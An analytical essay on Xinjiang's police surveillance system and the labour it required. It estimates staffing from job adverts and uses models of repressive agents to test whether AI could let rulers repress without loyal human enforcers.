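# Human labour in Xinjiang's surveillance system and whether AI could replace its enforcers

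## Xinjiang's surveillance system and the question it raises

Xinjiang is a region in the far north-west of China where, from 2016, the government built an unusually dense system of police surveillance and detained a large share of the Muslim population. People who write about technology and dictatorship often cite it as the model of high-tech repression, because the police there combined cameras, face recognition, phone scanning and a central database. But the system also employed very large numbers of police, contract staff and visiting officials. Xinjiang is therefore a useful test of the claim that AI will let rulers repress a population with fewer people willing to do the work. It would be an early example if the technology there replaced enforcers, but if it gave them more to do, the claim would have to rest on other evidence or on better technology.

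### The region and the crackdown to 2017

Xinjiang covers about a sixth of China's territory and has 25.85 million inhabitants, according to the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022). About 45 per cent are Uyghurs and about 42 per cent are Han Chinese, the majority in China as a whole. In 1953 over 75 per cent were Uyghurs and seven per cent were Han. Most of the change came from Han migration, which government policy encouraged. The Uyghurs speak a Turkic language and are mostly Sunni Muslims. The region also has smaller Turkic-speaking Muslim groups, such as Kazakhs and Kyrgyz, and writers often call all these peoples, including the Uyghurs, "Turkic Muslims". Many Uyghur activists reject the name Xinjiang, which means "new territory", and say East Turkestan instead (Abbasova, *UN Human Rights Office Reiterates Concerns Over Uyghur Rights in Xinjiang*).

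In July 2009, riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital. Adrian Zenz, a researcher who tracks Chinese police recruitment, told the US Congress that local forces could not stop the violence and that Beijing flew in nearly 30,000 paramilitary and special police from other parts of China (Zenz 2018). The regional government then started hiring police, first for the cities and from 2012 for small posts in the Uyghur countryside.

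*Xinjiang’s Rapidly Evolving Security State* (Zenz and Leibold, 2017) lists a series of attacks in 2013 and 2014, including a suicide car bombing in Beijing, a stabbing at Kunming's railway station and the bombing of a market in Urumqi. In response, Zhang Chunxian, then Xinjiang's party secretary, declared a "people's war on terror", and in May 2014 the government opened its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism and what it considers religious extremism. The government's tight control of information makes it hard to know how much of the violence had foreign backing and how much grew out of local grievances, according to Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

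Chen Quanguo became Xinjiang's party secretary, the most powerful post in the region, in August 2016. He came from Tibet, where he had introduced a network of street-corner police posts in 2011, and he ordered the same for Xinjiang. Police hiring rose to levels never before seen in China.

From April 2017 the authorities began sending Uyghurs and other Muslims in large numbers to what they call Vocational Education and Training Centres and most outside writers call camps. None of the former detainees who spoke to OHCHR could leave or see a lawyer, and most had spent between two and eighteen months inside. Nobody outside the government knows how many people were held. A UN committee cited estimates in 2018 that ranged from tens of thousands to over a million, and research on particular counties and townships put 10 to 20 per cent of minority adults in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018.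 Xinjiang's courts also sentenced 86,655 people to five years or more in prison in 2017, ten times as many as the year before.

The Chinese government describes the centres as schools that draw people away from extremism, and says all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. OHCHR concluded that large-scale arbitrary detention had taken place. It still stood by its findings in 2026, when its spokesperson told Abbasova that reports of arbitrary detention were still emerging.

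### The parts of the system

A convenience police station is a small street-corner post whose staff watch, patrol and run checks in one zone. According to Zenz, the dense parts of Urumqi and Kashgar had one every 300 to 500 metres. The name refers to services such as phone charging, umbrellas and basic medical supplies, which Zenz and Leibold regard as a way to make round-the-clock surveillance more acceptable.

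Checkpoints stand on main roads and at the entrances to villages, neighbourhoods and mosques. Staff search phones and compare faces with identity cards. At some checkpoints, the gate also collects the identifying numbers of every phone that passes through. One person told OHCHR that a two-and-a-half-hour road journey now took nine hours. Han travellers reportedly often went through a separate "green channel".

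Most of the people the police hired for this work were auxiliary police, called assistant police in some sources. They are contract staff with lower pay and entry requirements than regular officers, and in theory they have no enforcement powers of their own. They serve alongside better-trained forces. *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus 2023) notes that the People's Armed Police, a national paramilitary force, also patrols the streets and runs checkpoints.

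Grid management divides a town into small zones and gives each its own staff. Beijing and Shanghai tried it in the early 2000s, long before Chen came to Xinjiang. Urumqi's 875 communities became 6,281 grids, where police, auxiliaries and volunteers in red armbands make the rounds. According to Qu's *Extending Grassroots Power and Mobilizing the People*, a grid leader works with the neighbourhood office and local security posts to gather information about suspected "enemies", and also sets up patrols.

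Officials also watched people in their homes. The Fanghuiju programme, which began in 2014, sent 200,000 cadres (officials or employees of the party, the government or a state body) to villages and neighbourhoods to visit and monitor residents. A later campaign, "Becoming Family", paired officials with households, and by early 2018 the officials were living with those households for at least five days every two months. One woman whose husband was in a camp told OHCHR that "there was surveillance all day long". She said the visitors ate with her and sat by while she did homework with her children.

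The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police data system that combines records on residents from checkpoints, cameras, home visits and other sources. It sends officers alerts to investigate a person, vehicle or event. Officers and cadres use the system through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and had a security company reverse-engineer it.

### Six tasks

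A camp sentence or a night in a police station comes at the end of a good deal of other work. It helps to split that work into six tasks, which together make up the enforcement chain:

1. Collecting data. An official on a home visit types a resident's height, blood type and car colour into the IJOP app.
2. Flagging people. The IJOP picks out a household that has used more electricity than normal.
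3. Investigating them. An officer goes to the house, asks about the electricity, and chooses an explanation from a menu that includes renovation work and new appliances.
4. Deciding their fate. Officials settle whether someone goes to a camp. The "Karakax list", a leaked spreadsheet on 311 detainees from one district, gives grounds such as wearing a veil, or applying for a passport and then not leaving the country.
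5. Using force. A man who had recently come out of detention walked into a shopping mall, an orange alarm went off, and police took him to the station.
6. Supervising the staff. The app records an officer's location whenever he submits information, and scores officials on how they carry out their tasks.

The electricity case shows why the tasks need separate treatment. Software compared the meter reading with a norm, which no official could have done by hand for every home in the region. The comparison then led to a house call that would not otherwise have happened, and a person had to make it.

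Technology can affect an employer's need for workers through substitution or complementarity. In substitution, technology does a task that people used to do, so the employer needs fewer people. In complementarity, technology makes human work more productive or creates more of it, so the employer needs at least as many people as before.

It is not always obvious whether surveillance technology has saved labour or created more work. Urumqi had over 160,000 security cameras by 2016, and Zenz gives the number of staff who monitored them day and night as 1,000. Posting a guard on every corner would take far more people. But the region's police adverts had no category for video surveillance staff before 2014, so this was also a new line of work. A ruler who wants a fixed amount of surveillance will employ fewer people as a result, but one who wants as much as he can get may well use the saved labour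 for more surveillance and end up employing more.

Between July 2016 and June 2017, the party committee that oversees the police and courts in Xinjiang flagged 1,869,310 people for using Zapya, a file-sharing app, according to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. A computer can draw up such a list quickly, but investigating the people on it can take an enormous amount of work.

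### Automated repression or mass mobilisation

Some writers see Xinjiang as an early form of automated repression. The Uyghur Human Rights Project (2020), an advocacy group, called it "the world's first technology-driven surveillance state". Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* describes research that lists the IJOP alongside Lavender, the Israeli military's system for identifying militants. Chinese officials have encouraged this view. Meng Jianzhu, then the party's top security official, toured the region in 2017, praised its digital policing and asked for more big data and AI.

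The scale of the surveillance is a good argument for this reading. Millions of cameras are of little use if nobody can monitor the footage as it comes in. Chamila Liyanage's *Tyranny of City Brain*, which deals with China as a whole, treats this as the bottleneck of mass surveillance and AI as the way to overcome it. If that is right, the state may have hired so many auxiliaries in 2017 only because its machines could not yet do their work. Even Human Rights Watch, which found that much of the IJOP seemed to run on simple if-then rules, doubted that the authorities could keep up so many "labor-intensive investigations" and thought they might automate some of the data collection.

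Other writers see the system as a mass mobilisation of people equipped with software. The China Project's *Xinjiang* (2021) describes "swarms of low-level functionaries" who took direction from the platforms they carried as well as from the authorities. Zenz argues that official accounts overstated what digital policing could do, since the state still relied on large numbers of unarmed auxiliaries to watch video feeds, walk patrols, check identity cards and scan phones.

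The political scientist Minxin Pei makes the same case for the whole country. The publisher's summary of his book *The Sentinel State* (2023) calls China's surveillance system "above all a labor-intensive project". Pei gives some of the reasons in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Technology mainly catches what people do in public, and a target can put on a mask or leave his phone at home. On politically sensitive dates, local authorities may put five people on a single target. Pei drew much of his evidence from county yearbooks across China, so it does not settle whether the same is true of Xinjiang, where surveillance was far heavier. Both camps also ought to be a little less confident because, as Pei concedes, outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works. Nearly all the coverage rests on records of what the state bought.

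Xinjiang's surveillance system was both high-tech and labour-intensive. University of Technology Sydney's *Turning ghosts into humans* mentions surveillance technology, checkpoints and "interpersonal monitoring" together. In 2019 The New York Times described an "army of security personnel" that made minorities submit to data collection. People both collected the data and acted on the results. Whether the system replaced its enforcers may have quite different answers for different tasks. Software could take over flagging entirely while the checkpoints needed just as many people as before, or more if the flags multiplied. It is therefore better to ask, for each task, who did it before, who does it now, and how much work the change passes on to the next task.

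### Fewer people and less loyal people

The claim about AI concerns loyalty as well as labour costs. Rulers need many people who are willing to carry out their orders, and this limit on their power is called the loyalty constraint. Soldiers may hesitate to fire on civilians, but a machine in their place would have neither discretion nor conscience. Tokson (2025) describes this as one of the dangers of automated enforcement in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*. The constraint also applies to routine work, since an auxiliary who waved a neighbour through a checkpoint, or a cadre who left a prayer mat out of his report, would weaken surveillance slightly.

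Technology could weaken this constraint without removing anyone's job. A government that can see which enforcers are slacking can use people who dislike the work, so long as they fear the consequences of doing it badly. The app's scores and location records gave Xinjiang's authorities some of the tools for this. Officials had reason to be afraid, because during the Strike Hard campaign the authorities also detained officials they judged disloyal, and Human Rights Watch considered the danger greatest for minority cadres.

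A government that replaced half its police with software could depend more heavily on those who remained, especially the engineers and commanders who could turn the software off. Staff numbers alone therefore don't measure how much a government needs willing enforcers. In Xinjiang, that need could have shrunk even as the number of staff grew.

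## The theory that AI frees rulers from needing loyal agents

A ruler who wants to repress a population needs other people to do most of the work, and those people have their own aims. Political scientists treat this as an agency problem, which arises whenever one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) without seeing everything the agent does. The theory that AI frees rulers from needing loyal enforcers means, in effect, that AI solves this problem. Its plausibility depends on which part of the problem AI is supposed to solve, because enforcers can fail a ruler in quite different ways.

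### How enforcers fail their rulers

An enforcer can shirk, for example by doing the job carelessly or pocketing the money meant for it. He can also refuse an order or defect to the ruler's opponents. If he has enough weapons and allies, he can threaten or replace the ruler.

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, grew substantially through the 1980s and became the largest secret police in the world relative to population, according to *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024). On 8 October 1989, the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and its security minister, Erich Mielke, ordered it to arrest a large number of people and hold them indefinitely to end the protests spreading across the country. The local precincts ignored the order, so the regime could not use the enormous force it had for this purpose.

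In *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, the political scientist Milan Svolik (2012) examines the danger that enforcers turn on the ruler. He points out that police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression but lack the people, equipment and training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands. A dictator needs soldiers for that, but the weapons and privileges that let them crush the opposition also let them act against him. Svolik calls this a moral hazard. The dictator must choose between a weak army, which may leave him unable to stop the masses from overthrowing him, and a strong one, which may overthrow him itself.

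Tunisia's presidents, Habib Bourguiba and then Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, deliberately kept the army small, badly equipped and out of politics, and left repression to the internal security forces. When protests overwhelmed those forces, Ben Ali ordered the army to help, but its chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, refused. Ben Ali fled in January 2011. Egypt's rulers had relied on their army since 1952, and in return it got businesses of its own. After the 2011 uprising, the generals governed the country for a time and proposed that they alone control the army's budget.

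In *Contracting on Violence*, Svolik (2013) used a mathematical model to predict that military interventions are most likely where the threat from the masses is moderate, and he found support for this in a large dataset of interventions. A ruler who faces little unrest can do without soldiers. One who faces a great deal gives soldiers whatever they want, so they have no need to seize it. When the threat is moderate, the ruler and the military each test how far they can push the other, and the military may intervene if one of them pushes too far.

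Rulers therefore have to reward their soldiers and police. The game theorist Scott Tyson, who has written on the agency problem in repression, regards the form of that reward as the central question. It could be money, a say over policy, or a reorganisation of the government in their favour. The University of Rochester's *Game theorist Scott Tyson puzzles over what makes autocrats successful* also reports his view that researchers don't yet know what causes repression. Military regimes repress more than others, but it isn't clear whether strong armies lead to repression or whether rulers who want to repress build strong armies. Enforcers also care about how secure the ruler is. In a formal model in *Repressive agent defections*, leaders repress partly to distort how likely they seem to fall, which makes their agents less inclined to desert them.

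### Why a bigger force can be a weaker one

Paying enforcers more does not always get the ruler more repression. Dragu and Gieczewski show this with a small model. A ruler has wealth $W$ and gives a budget $B$ to a security agent. The agent spends $S$ of it on security and keeps the rest. The regime survives with probability $\alpha S$, where $\alpha$ is the agent's competence. If the regime falls, the agent loses a share $\gamma$ of what he kept, so $\gamma$ measures how far his fortunes depend on the ruler's. The ruler can neither see how much the agent really spends nor punish him for spending too little. The agent therefore picks $S$ to maximise

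$$(B-S)(1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha S)$$

and the answer is

$$S=\frac{B}{2}-\frac{1-\gamma}{2\alpha\gamma}$$

or zero, if that comes out negative.

Even an agent who would lose everything if the regime fell ($\gamma = 1$) keeps half the budget. He protects the regime only to protect his own gains, and he would have none if he spent the whole budget on security.

The ruler knows all this when he sets the budget. Suppose his wealth is 1 and the agent is fully competent ($\alpha = 1$). With a completely dependent agent, the ruler does best with a budget of 0.5, and 0.25 of it goes to security. With an agent who could save a third of his gains if the regime fell ($\gamma = 2/3$), the best budget is 0.75, and only 0.125 goes to security. The ruler spends half as much again and gets half the protection. (In the full model the ruler is also unsure how competent the agent is, but Dragu and Gieczewski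 say the findings hold without that.)

A large security budget can therefore be a symptom of unreliable enforcers. Dragu and Gieczewski extend the warning to counts of personnel, which researchers often use to measure a state's capacity for repression. The number of police the state paid in Xinjiang does not measure how much repression it got from them.

Rulers can also try to recruit people who have no good alternative to the regime. Svolik's example is Syria, where the al-Asad family favoured Alawis, members of its own minority sect, for important security posts. An Alawi officer might well fear that all Alawis would fall with the regime, which puts him close to $\gamma = 1$ in the model. But a force recruited from a narrow group may be safe for the ruler and still be bad at watching the public, because it has few contacts in the communities it polices. A force recruited from those communities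 learns more, but its members are more likely to have relatives among the people they are supposed to arrest. If surveillance technology such as phone scans and cameras can do the job of a well-connected local informer, a ruler can use outsiders who have no local contacts.

Only part of this theory applies to Xinjiang. A contract policeman in Kashgar could not overthrow the government in Beijing, which could also fly in forces from the rest of China, as it did in 2009. The government had to worry instead about staff who shirked, deliberately ignored offences or refused orders. Xinjiang can therefore help show whether technology keeps low-ranking enforcers at their work, but it is poor evidence on whether technology protects a dictator from his generals.

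### The case that AI solves the problem

The argument itself is short:

1. A ruler needs people to carry out repression.
2. These people limit what he can do, because some of them will shirk, refuse or change sides.
3. AI can do their work with very few human operators.
4. AI will do what the ruler orders.
5. So a ruler with good enough AI can repress without those limits.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocracies depend on people to follow orders, and that many people will go only so far in treating others cruelly. He thinks autocracies with powerful AI would not have these limits. He names the Chinese Communist Party as the actor he worries about most, partly because it already uses AI surveillance against Uyghurs.

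Tokson, a law professor, gives an example of how relying on human soldiers limits a ruler. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back, and the soldiers did not shoot. One soldier pointed his rifle at an opposition spokeswoman who had grabbed it. He backed down when she asked whether he wasn't ashamed of himself, whereas an armed robot would presumably have carried on.

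The example is a good one, but it comes from a democracy, where soldiers had good reason to think the order was illegitimate and that the president might soon be gone. Many rulers have found all the willing people they needed. If Beijing could hire as many enforcers as it liked in Xinjiang and get them to do almost anything, the second step of the argument fails there, and AI would save the government some wages but leave its power much the same. The theory therefore depends on showing both that machines could do an enforcer's job and that human enforcers were holding the ruler back.

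On the third step, Tokson argues that a largely automated police force would need far fewer people than a traditional one. Software that picks out unusual activity lets a department monitor a large area without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of video. He also describes police robots that patrol public places in China, scan faces for wanted people, and follow anyone they identify until the police arrive. These robots are a weak example of replacing police because they still rely on officers to come. Other robots in his account can knock a suspect over or immobilise him with a net, which supports the argument much better.

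Amodei imagines far more capable machines, including millions or billions of armed drones that could follow every citizen around, and an AI that reads all the world's electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who never said so openly. He says this would go beyond anything that exists today, even in China. Because his argument is about what AI may make possible, a police database from 2017 can't refute it. The database also doesn't prove that the change has already happened.

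The fourth step also needs some care, because companies can train AI models to refuse. Amodei mentions that Anthropic's models have a hard rule against helping anyone make biological weapons, though he concedes that determined users can get round any model's safeguards. A state that trains its own models could leave such rules out. Its AI would then obey whoever controlled it, who might not be the ruler. Tokson writes that in a world of automated enforcement, "any small group of persons with command privileges" could dominate a jurisdiction, which should worry the dictator as well as the public. The soldiers in Svolik's account have leverage because the ruler can't do without them, and in an automated system the few people who hold the passwords would have the same kind of leverage. Svolik quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a sultan or emperor could drive his subjects like beasts but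 had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". AI might reduce the guard to a dozen engineers, but the ruler would still need their loyalty.

### Fewer agents, less loyal agents, no agents

The claim that AI will let rulers do without loyal enforcers can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

One version of the theory is that AI reduces the number of agents a ruler needs. Tokson argues that this makes autocracy easier to establish, since a commander has fewer people to win over. But a ruler who needs fewer people for a given amount of repression won't necessarily employ fewer overall, since he may choose to repress more.

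**Less loyal agents.** The ruler employs as many people as before, or more, but doesn't need them to believe in the work, because he can see whether they do it. Dragu and Gieczewski's model can help illustrate how much he might gain. In their model, the ruler can't observe what the agent spends on security. If he could, and could force the agent to spend the whole budget on it, a ruler with wealth of 1 would again set a budget of 0.5, but all of it would go to security. (This goes beyond their paper and ignores the agent's wages.) He would get twice the protection that he gets from a completely dependent agent he can't watch, for the same money. The agent's loyalty, $\gamma$, would no longer matter.

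Real monitoring will never be that good. A phone app can record that an officer visited a house at 14:10, but it is much harder to record whether he asked the questions that would have got the family into trouble. Somebody at the top must also read the results and act on them, so the ruler still needs that person to be loyal. Still, a ruler can trust only so many people, and needing loyal people only at the top would be a great advantage to him.

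In the **no-agents** version, machines do everything, including the arrests and the shooting. Tokson's extreme case is a single person who dominates an area without human allies or supporters. Only this version of the claim would free a ruler entirely from needing loyal agents. Tokson notes that a fully automated system also has no whistleblowers. Much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang comes from leaked documents.

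The "no agents" claim also requires far more of the technology. A machine that does 90 per cent of the work would be enough for a ruler who wants fewer agents, but not for one who wants none, because the people who do the rest, who may be the ones with the guns, can still refuse.

### How automation can create more work

Each task in the enforcement chain creates work for the next one, so using a machine for part of the job does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. The "fewer agents" claim would hold if the amount of work stayed the same.

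The number of staff a system needs is

$$\text{Staff}=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,h_i\,(1-a_i)}{H}$$

For each task $i$, $c_i$ is the number of cases per week, $h_i$ is the hours a person takes to do one case by hand, and $a_i$ is the share of that work that machines do. $H$ is the hours one person works per week. Automating a task raises its $a_i$, which reduces the staff for that task. Automation may also raise $c_i$ for that task and for those further down the chain.

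In an invented example, police in a town check 10,000 people a week by hand. Each check takes six minutes, so the checks take 1,000 hours. The police flag one person in a hundred and spend five hours investigating each, which adds 500 hours. If staff work 50 hours a week each, the town needs 30 of them to cover the 1,500 hours, with 20 doing checks and ten doing investigations.

Now a machine takes over the checks completely. What happens next depends on how many checks the ruler wants and how many people the machine flags:

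| | Checks a week | People flagged | Hours of human work | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by hand | 10,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 30 |
| Automated checks, same number | 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 10 |
| Ten times the checks, same flag rate | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Ten times the checks, more precise system | 100,000 | 50 | 250 | 5 |

The machine replaces human checkers equally well in all three automated cases, but the town ends up with anywhere from five to 100 staff. If 100,000 checks lead to 300 investigations, a flag rate of 0.3 per cent, the town needs as many staff as it did before it bought the machine. At a higher flag rate, it needs more.

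The system's precision and the ruler's threshold determine the flag rate. Precision is the share of flagged people who are really the kind of person the ruler is after. If the town contains 40 such people and the system finds them all, a list of 1,000 names has a precision of four per cent and a list of 50 has a precision of 80 per cent. The threshold is how suspicious somebody has to look before the police investigate. A ruler who would rather question a thousand harmless people than miss one opponent will set a low threshold and will need enough staff to investigate everyone flagged.

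In Xinjiang, the threshold for suspicion may well have mattered more than the AI's precision. If the aim was to find everyone who had the file-sharing app Zapya, a better system would have produced much the same list of 1.87 million people. The list was long because the authorities had decided that an ordinary app was suspicious. The number of officers needed to investigate everyone on it also depends on the deadline. At the invented rate of five hours per person, it would take about 3,600 officers to finish in a year, or about 47,000 to finish in four weeks.

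Detention makes the effect larger because each detainee requires work every week. Suppose one investigation in ten leads to a year in a camp, and each detainee takes two hours of staff time a week. With 100 investigations a week, the camp holds 520 people after a year and needs about 21 staff. With 1,000 investigations a week, it holds 5,200 and needs 208 staff, more than twice the number of investigators. The total payroll grows from 51 people to 308, even though the automation works well and the checks are free.

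There are three decent replies to this. First, machines could also take over the later tasks. If AI did four fifths of each investigation, the 1,000 investigations would need only 20 staff, and the town's total for checks and investigations would fall back below its original 30. The extra work appears only where a task that still needs people comes after one that doesn't. Second, people adapt. Once they learn that an app leads to a police visit, they delete it, and the number of cases drops. Tokson cites early evidence that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. If deterrence works that well, a surveillance system might need many staff in its first years and far fewer later. Third, rulers have limited money. The ruler in Dragu and Gieczewski's model wants to keep as much of his wealth as he can, and such a ruler would stop adding investigations once they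 cost more than they were worth to him.

Automation doesn't necessarily reduce the number of enforcers, but the growth in staff needn't last. It could stop because the machines get better at the later tasks, because the population is too frightened to trigger many flags, or because the ruler decides he has detained enough people.

### What to expect in Xinjiang

If technology let Xinjiang's government employ fewer agents, staff numbers should have fallen in the tasks that software took over, without rising by more than that in other tasks. The record police hiring under Chen Quanguo seems to count against this claim but doesn't settle it, because surveillance expanded enormously at the same time. Without the technology, the government might have hired even more people or given up on watching everyone. The years after the build-up offer a better test. If staff numbers fell while the authorities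 kept up the same level of control, the technology, or the fear it produced, was probably saving labour. A fall that came only from closing camps and checkpoints would be weak evidence that the software saved labour.

Evidence that flags multiplied faster than officers could deal with them would support the formula's pessimistic case. Likely signs would include overworked investigators, quotas, and decisions made in bulk with little attention to the person concerned. Hiring should also be concentrated in the tasks that follow a flag, such as home visits, interrogation and guarding. A boom in hiring people only to enter data would instead suggest that the authorities hadn't automated the first task in the chain.

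The "less loyal agents" claim could be true whatever the number of staff. If it is true of Xinjiang, the evidence should show that the authorities were willing to use people they had reason to distrust, including members of the minorities under surveillance, and gave them little training. It should also show that the authorities caught shirkers largely through location records, scores and similar data, and that enforcers feared this enough to do work they disliked. If the authorities instead relied on ideological vetting, outsiders with no local ties and informers among the staff, the technology had not much reduced their need for loyal agents. Fear alone proves little either way, since dictators also used it to control their police before computers existed.

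Xinjiang's surveillance system still depended on people. When the alarm went off in the shopping mall, police officers came and took the man away. The region therefore can't confirm the "no agents" claim, but it can show which tasks people still did after the state had spent heavily on automating the rest. AI would have to take over those tasks before a ruler could manage without anyone's cooperation.

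## How many people the system employed

Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force. The most commonly quoted figure, 478 police per 100,000 residents in 2017, is an estimate Adrian Zenz and James Leibold made from job adverts. Carrdus still used it in 2023. The estimate is reasonable, but it depends on how many of the advertised posts were filled. It also covers only the police, and most of the people who did the system's work were not police.

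### What the adverts show

In 2006 the region began to advertise its public and civil service jobs online to be more transparent. Zenz and Leibold collected the adverts from hundreds of websites and recorded the number of posts, the type of job and the requirements for residency, ethnicity and schooling. They explain their counting method in a later article, the Jamestown Foundation's *Chen Quanguo* (2017). They left out adverts for fewer than 50 posts, used the ID numbers on many posts to avoid double counting, and ignored notices that readvertised unfilled posts.

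The police fall into three tiers. Regular officers and the heavily armed special police units are at the top and have civil service jobs. Below them, sub-station officers run small police posts, often in villages, with up to three auxiliaries under each officer. Contract auxiliaries are at the bottom. There are separate totals for the police and for a wider category of "security-related" posts, which also includes jobs in courts and prisons.

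The fullest figures are the ones that Zenz (2018), in *China’s Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, gave to the US Congress. Between 2003 and 2005 Xinjiang advertised about 450 police officer posts a year. The number reached 2,919 in 2008, and recruitment grew again after the Urumqi riots. All of this looks small beside what Chen Quanguo did. In his first 12 months as party secretary, the region advertised 100,680 security posts, compared with 64,505 in the whole decade before he arrived. Police posts made up 97,629 of the new adverts and 45,056 of the old ones. About 86 per cent of the new posts were for auxiliaries. (Zenz calls these people "new hires", but he is counting adverts.)

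Other provinces were also recruiting auxiliaries, but far fewer. From January to September 2017, Xinjiang advertised 301 auxiliary posts per 100,000 people, while Guangdong advertised seven and Zhejiang fewer than four. Zenz warns that these adverts are scattered and hard to collect, so he and Leibold may have missed many in provinces they had studied less. But that would explain a 40-fold gap only if they had missed almost all of the adverts in those provinces.

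### From adverts to a police force

To get from adverts to the number of police, Zenz needed a starting point and two assumptions. The calculation goes like this:

1. Estimate how many police Xinjiang had in 2007. Zenz puts the national total for that year at 1.75 million and supposes that Xinjiang had 75 per cent as many police per person as the country as a whole, which gives 21,480.
2. Add up the police posts that the region advertised from 2008 to August 2017. There were 140,039.
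3. Assume that it filled 75 per cent of them, which means 105,029 recruits.
4. Take off three per cent of the force each year for retirement, death and other departures. This leaves 112,886 police in 2017.
5. Divide by the 2015 population, about 23.6 million, to get 478 per 100,000.

The total in step 2 is calculated from Zenz's other figures, since he does not state it. The 45,056 police posts from before Chen, minus the 2,646 from 2006 and 2007, plus the 97,629 under Chen, come to 140,039. Three quarters of that matches his number of recruits.

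The footnote to the estimate of 112,886 contains a small mistake. It gives the final force as 21,480 plus 105,029, but that adds up to 126,509, which is the force before anybody leaves. Losing three per cent a year over the decade would account for roughly the difference, so the estimate is probably right and the footnote just leaves out the subtraction for departures.

A more serious problem is that Zenz's national figures are inconsistent. He estimates that China had 2.625 million police in 2017, or 212 per 100,000 people, which implies a population of 1.24 billion. China had about 1.39 billion people, so the rate should be roughly 189. Xinjiang's rate would then be 2.5 times the national rate, rather than the 2.3 times that Zenz reports.

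On the other hand, Zenz's ratio may overstate how heavily Xinjiang was policed compared with China as a whole. He estimated the national total by projecting forward from the two million uniformed police China had in 2011 and adding an allowance for the auxiliaries other regions had recruited since. If those regions had far more auxiliaries than he allowed for, he is comparing a Xinjiang force made up mostly of auxiliaries with a national one that leaves most of them out. The exact ratio is therefore not very reliable.

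### How many of the posts were real

The most important assumption is the 75 per cent hiring rate in step 3. In March 2017 Zenz and Leibold had thought that 80 to 90 per cent of advertised posts led to a hire. By September they had some results, which varied widely. Nine rounds of auxiliary recruitment in 2016 filled 86 per cent of their posts, but 12 rounds in 2017 filled 63 per cent. Urumqi filled 90 per cent of its convenience police station posts in 2016, while similar rounds elsewhere the next year filled 38 to 41 per cent.

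If the hiring rate changes and the rest of the calculation stays as it is, the results are roughly these:

| Share of posts filled | Police in 2017 | Police per 100,000 people | Multiple of the corrected national rate (189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 132,000 | 560 | 3.0 |
| 75% (Zenz's assumption) | 113,000 | 478 | 2.5 |
| 63% | 97,000 | 412 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 68,000 | 286 | 1.5 |
| 22% | 44,000 | 188 | 1.0 |

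The 40 per cent row assumes too low a fill rate, because it applies the worst results of 2017 to every advert since 2008, and recruitment of formal police usually filled more than 80 per cent of posts. If the fill rate was that low only in Chen's first year, Xinjiang had about 335 police per 100,000 people. The region would fall to the national average only if more than three quarters of all the posts advertised since 2008 had stayed empty, and none of the recruitment rounds that Zenz and Leibold found went nearly that badly. The starting point matters little, since the final figure drops by about 14 per 100,000 if Xinjiang had only 60 per cent of the national police rate in 2007.

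So it's safe to say that Xinjiang had an unusually large police force, and much less safe to say how large.

Government accounts also suggest that the build-up was real. Xinjiang's spending on domestic security rose from 30.05 billion RMB in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017, according to regional government figures that the Jamestown Foundation reported in 2018. New auxiliaries can explain only a small part of the increase. They earned about 4,700 RMB a month on average, so even 73,000 of them (three quarters of the police posts from Chen's first year) would cost about 4.1 billion RMB a year, or 15 per cent of the increase. The government must have spent the rest on other things, such as buildings, equipment or other staff.

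The empty posts are also weak evidence on whether a shortage of willing people held the government back. In 2017 it wanted more auxiliaries than it could get, although the job paid about 50% more than ordinary work in small private businesses. Zenz and Leibold think the number of vacancies had made it hard to attract applicants. The vacancies don't show that people refused on principle, since some may have failed the exam or lived too far away. Still, the supply of recruits seems to have limited hiring, at least at the wages offered.

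### Street corners and camera rooms

Most of the new auxiliaries were for the convenience police stations. Xinjiang had about 7,500 of these stations by the middle of 2017, or 32 for every 100,000 people. (The Jamestown Foundation article gives 323 because of a misplaced decimal point.) The adverts were for 12 auxiliaries per station. At that rate, the stations would need 90,000 people, slightly more than all the auxiliary posts from Chen's first year.

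Actual staffing varied a lot. In Aksu, a prefecture in the west of the region, the quota was 20 to 30 people per station, depending on the number of floors. Hotan, in the south, had 1,130 stations with six officers each, who worked 12-hour shifts in groups of three. This left nobody to cover days off, so each officer would have worked 84 hours a week. Keeping three officers on duty around the clock with a 50-hour week would require about ten people. A camera outside the station does not reduce that number as long as the government wants somebody there who can stop a passer-by. Chen told the new police to respond to any sign of trouble in under a minute.

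Watching cameras takes far fewer people. If Urumqi's 1,000 camera monitors worked eight-hour shifts every day, 333 of them would be on duty at any moment, each responsible for 480 of the city's 160,000 cameras. If they worked five days a week, about 240 would be on duty, with 670 cameras each. At one second per camera, a monitor would take between eight and 11 minutes to check them all.

So nobody was watching most of the footage live. Software may have scanned some of it, and the police could look at recordings after an incident, but a lot of it probably went unseen. Auxiliaries also monitored video feeds as part of their ordinary work, so the number of watchers was higher than 1,000. But even 10,000 watchers would have had dozens of cameras each.

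Urumqi's cameras created 1,000 jobs and mostly made possible a kind of surveillance that had not existed before, rather than replacing workers. Even if one person could follow 20 feeds at once, monitoring the whole network live would take 8,000 people at a time, or 24,000 on three shifts without days off, and no city would have hired that many.

### The enforcers who were not police

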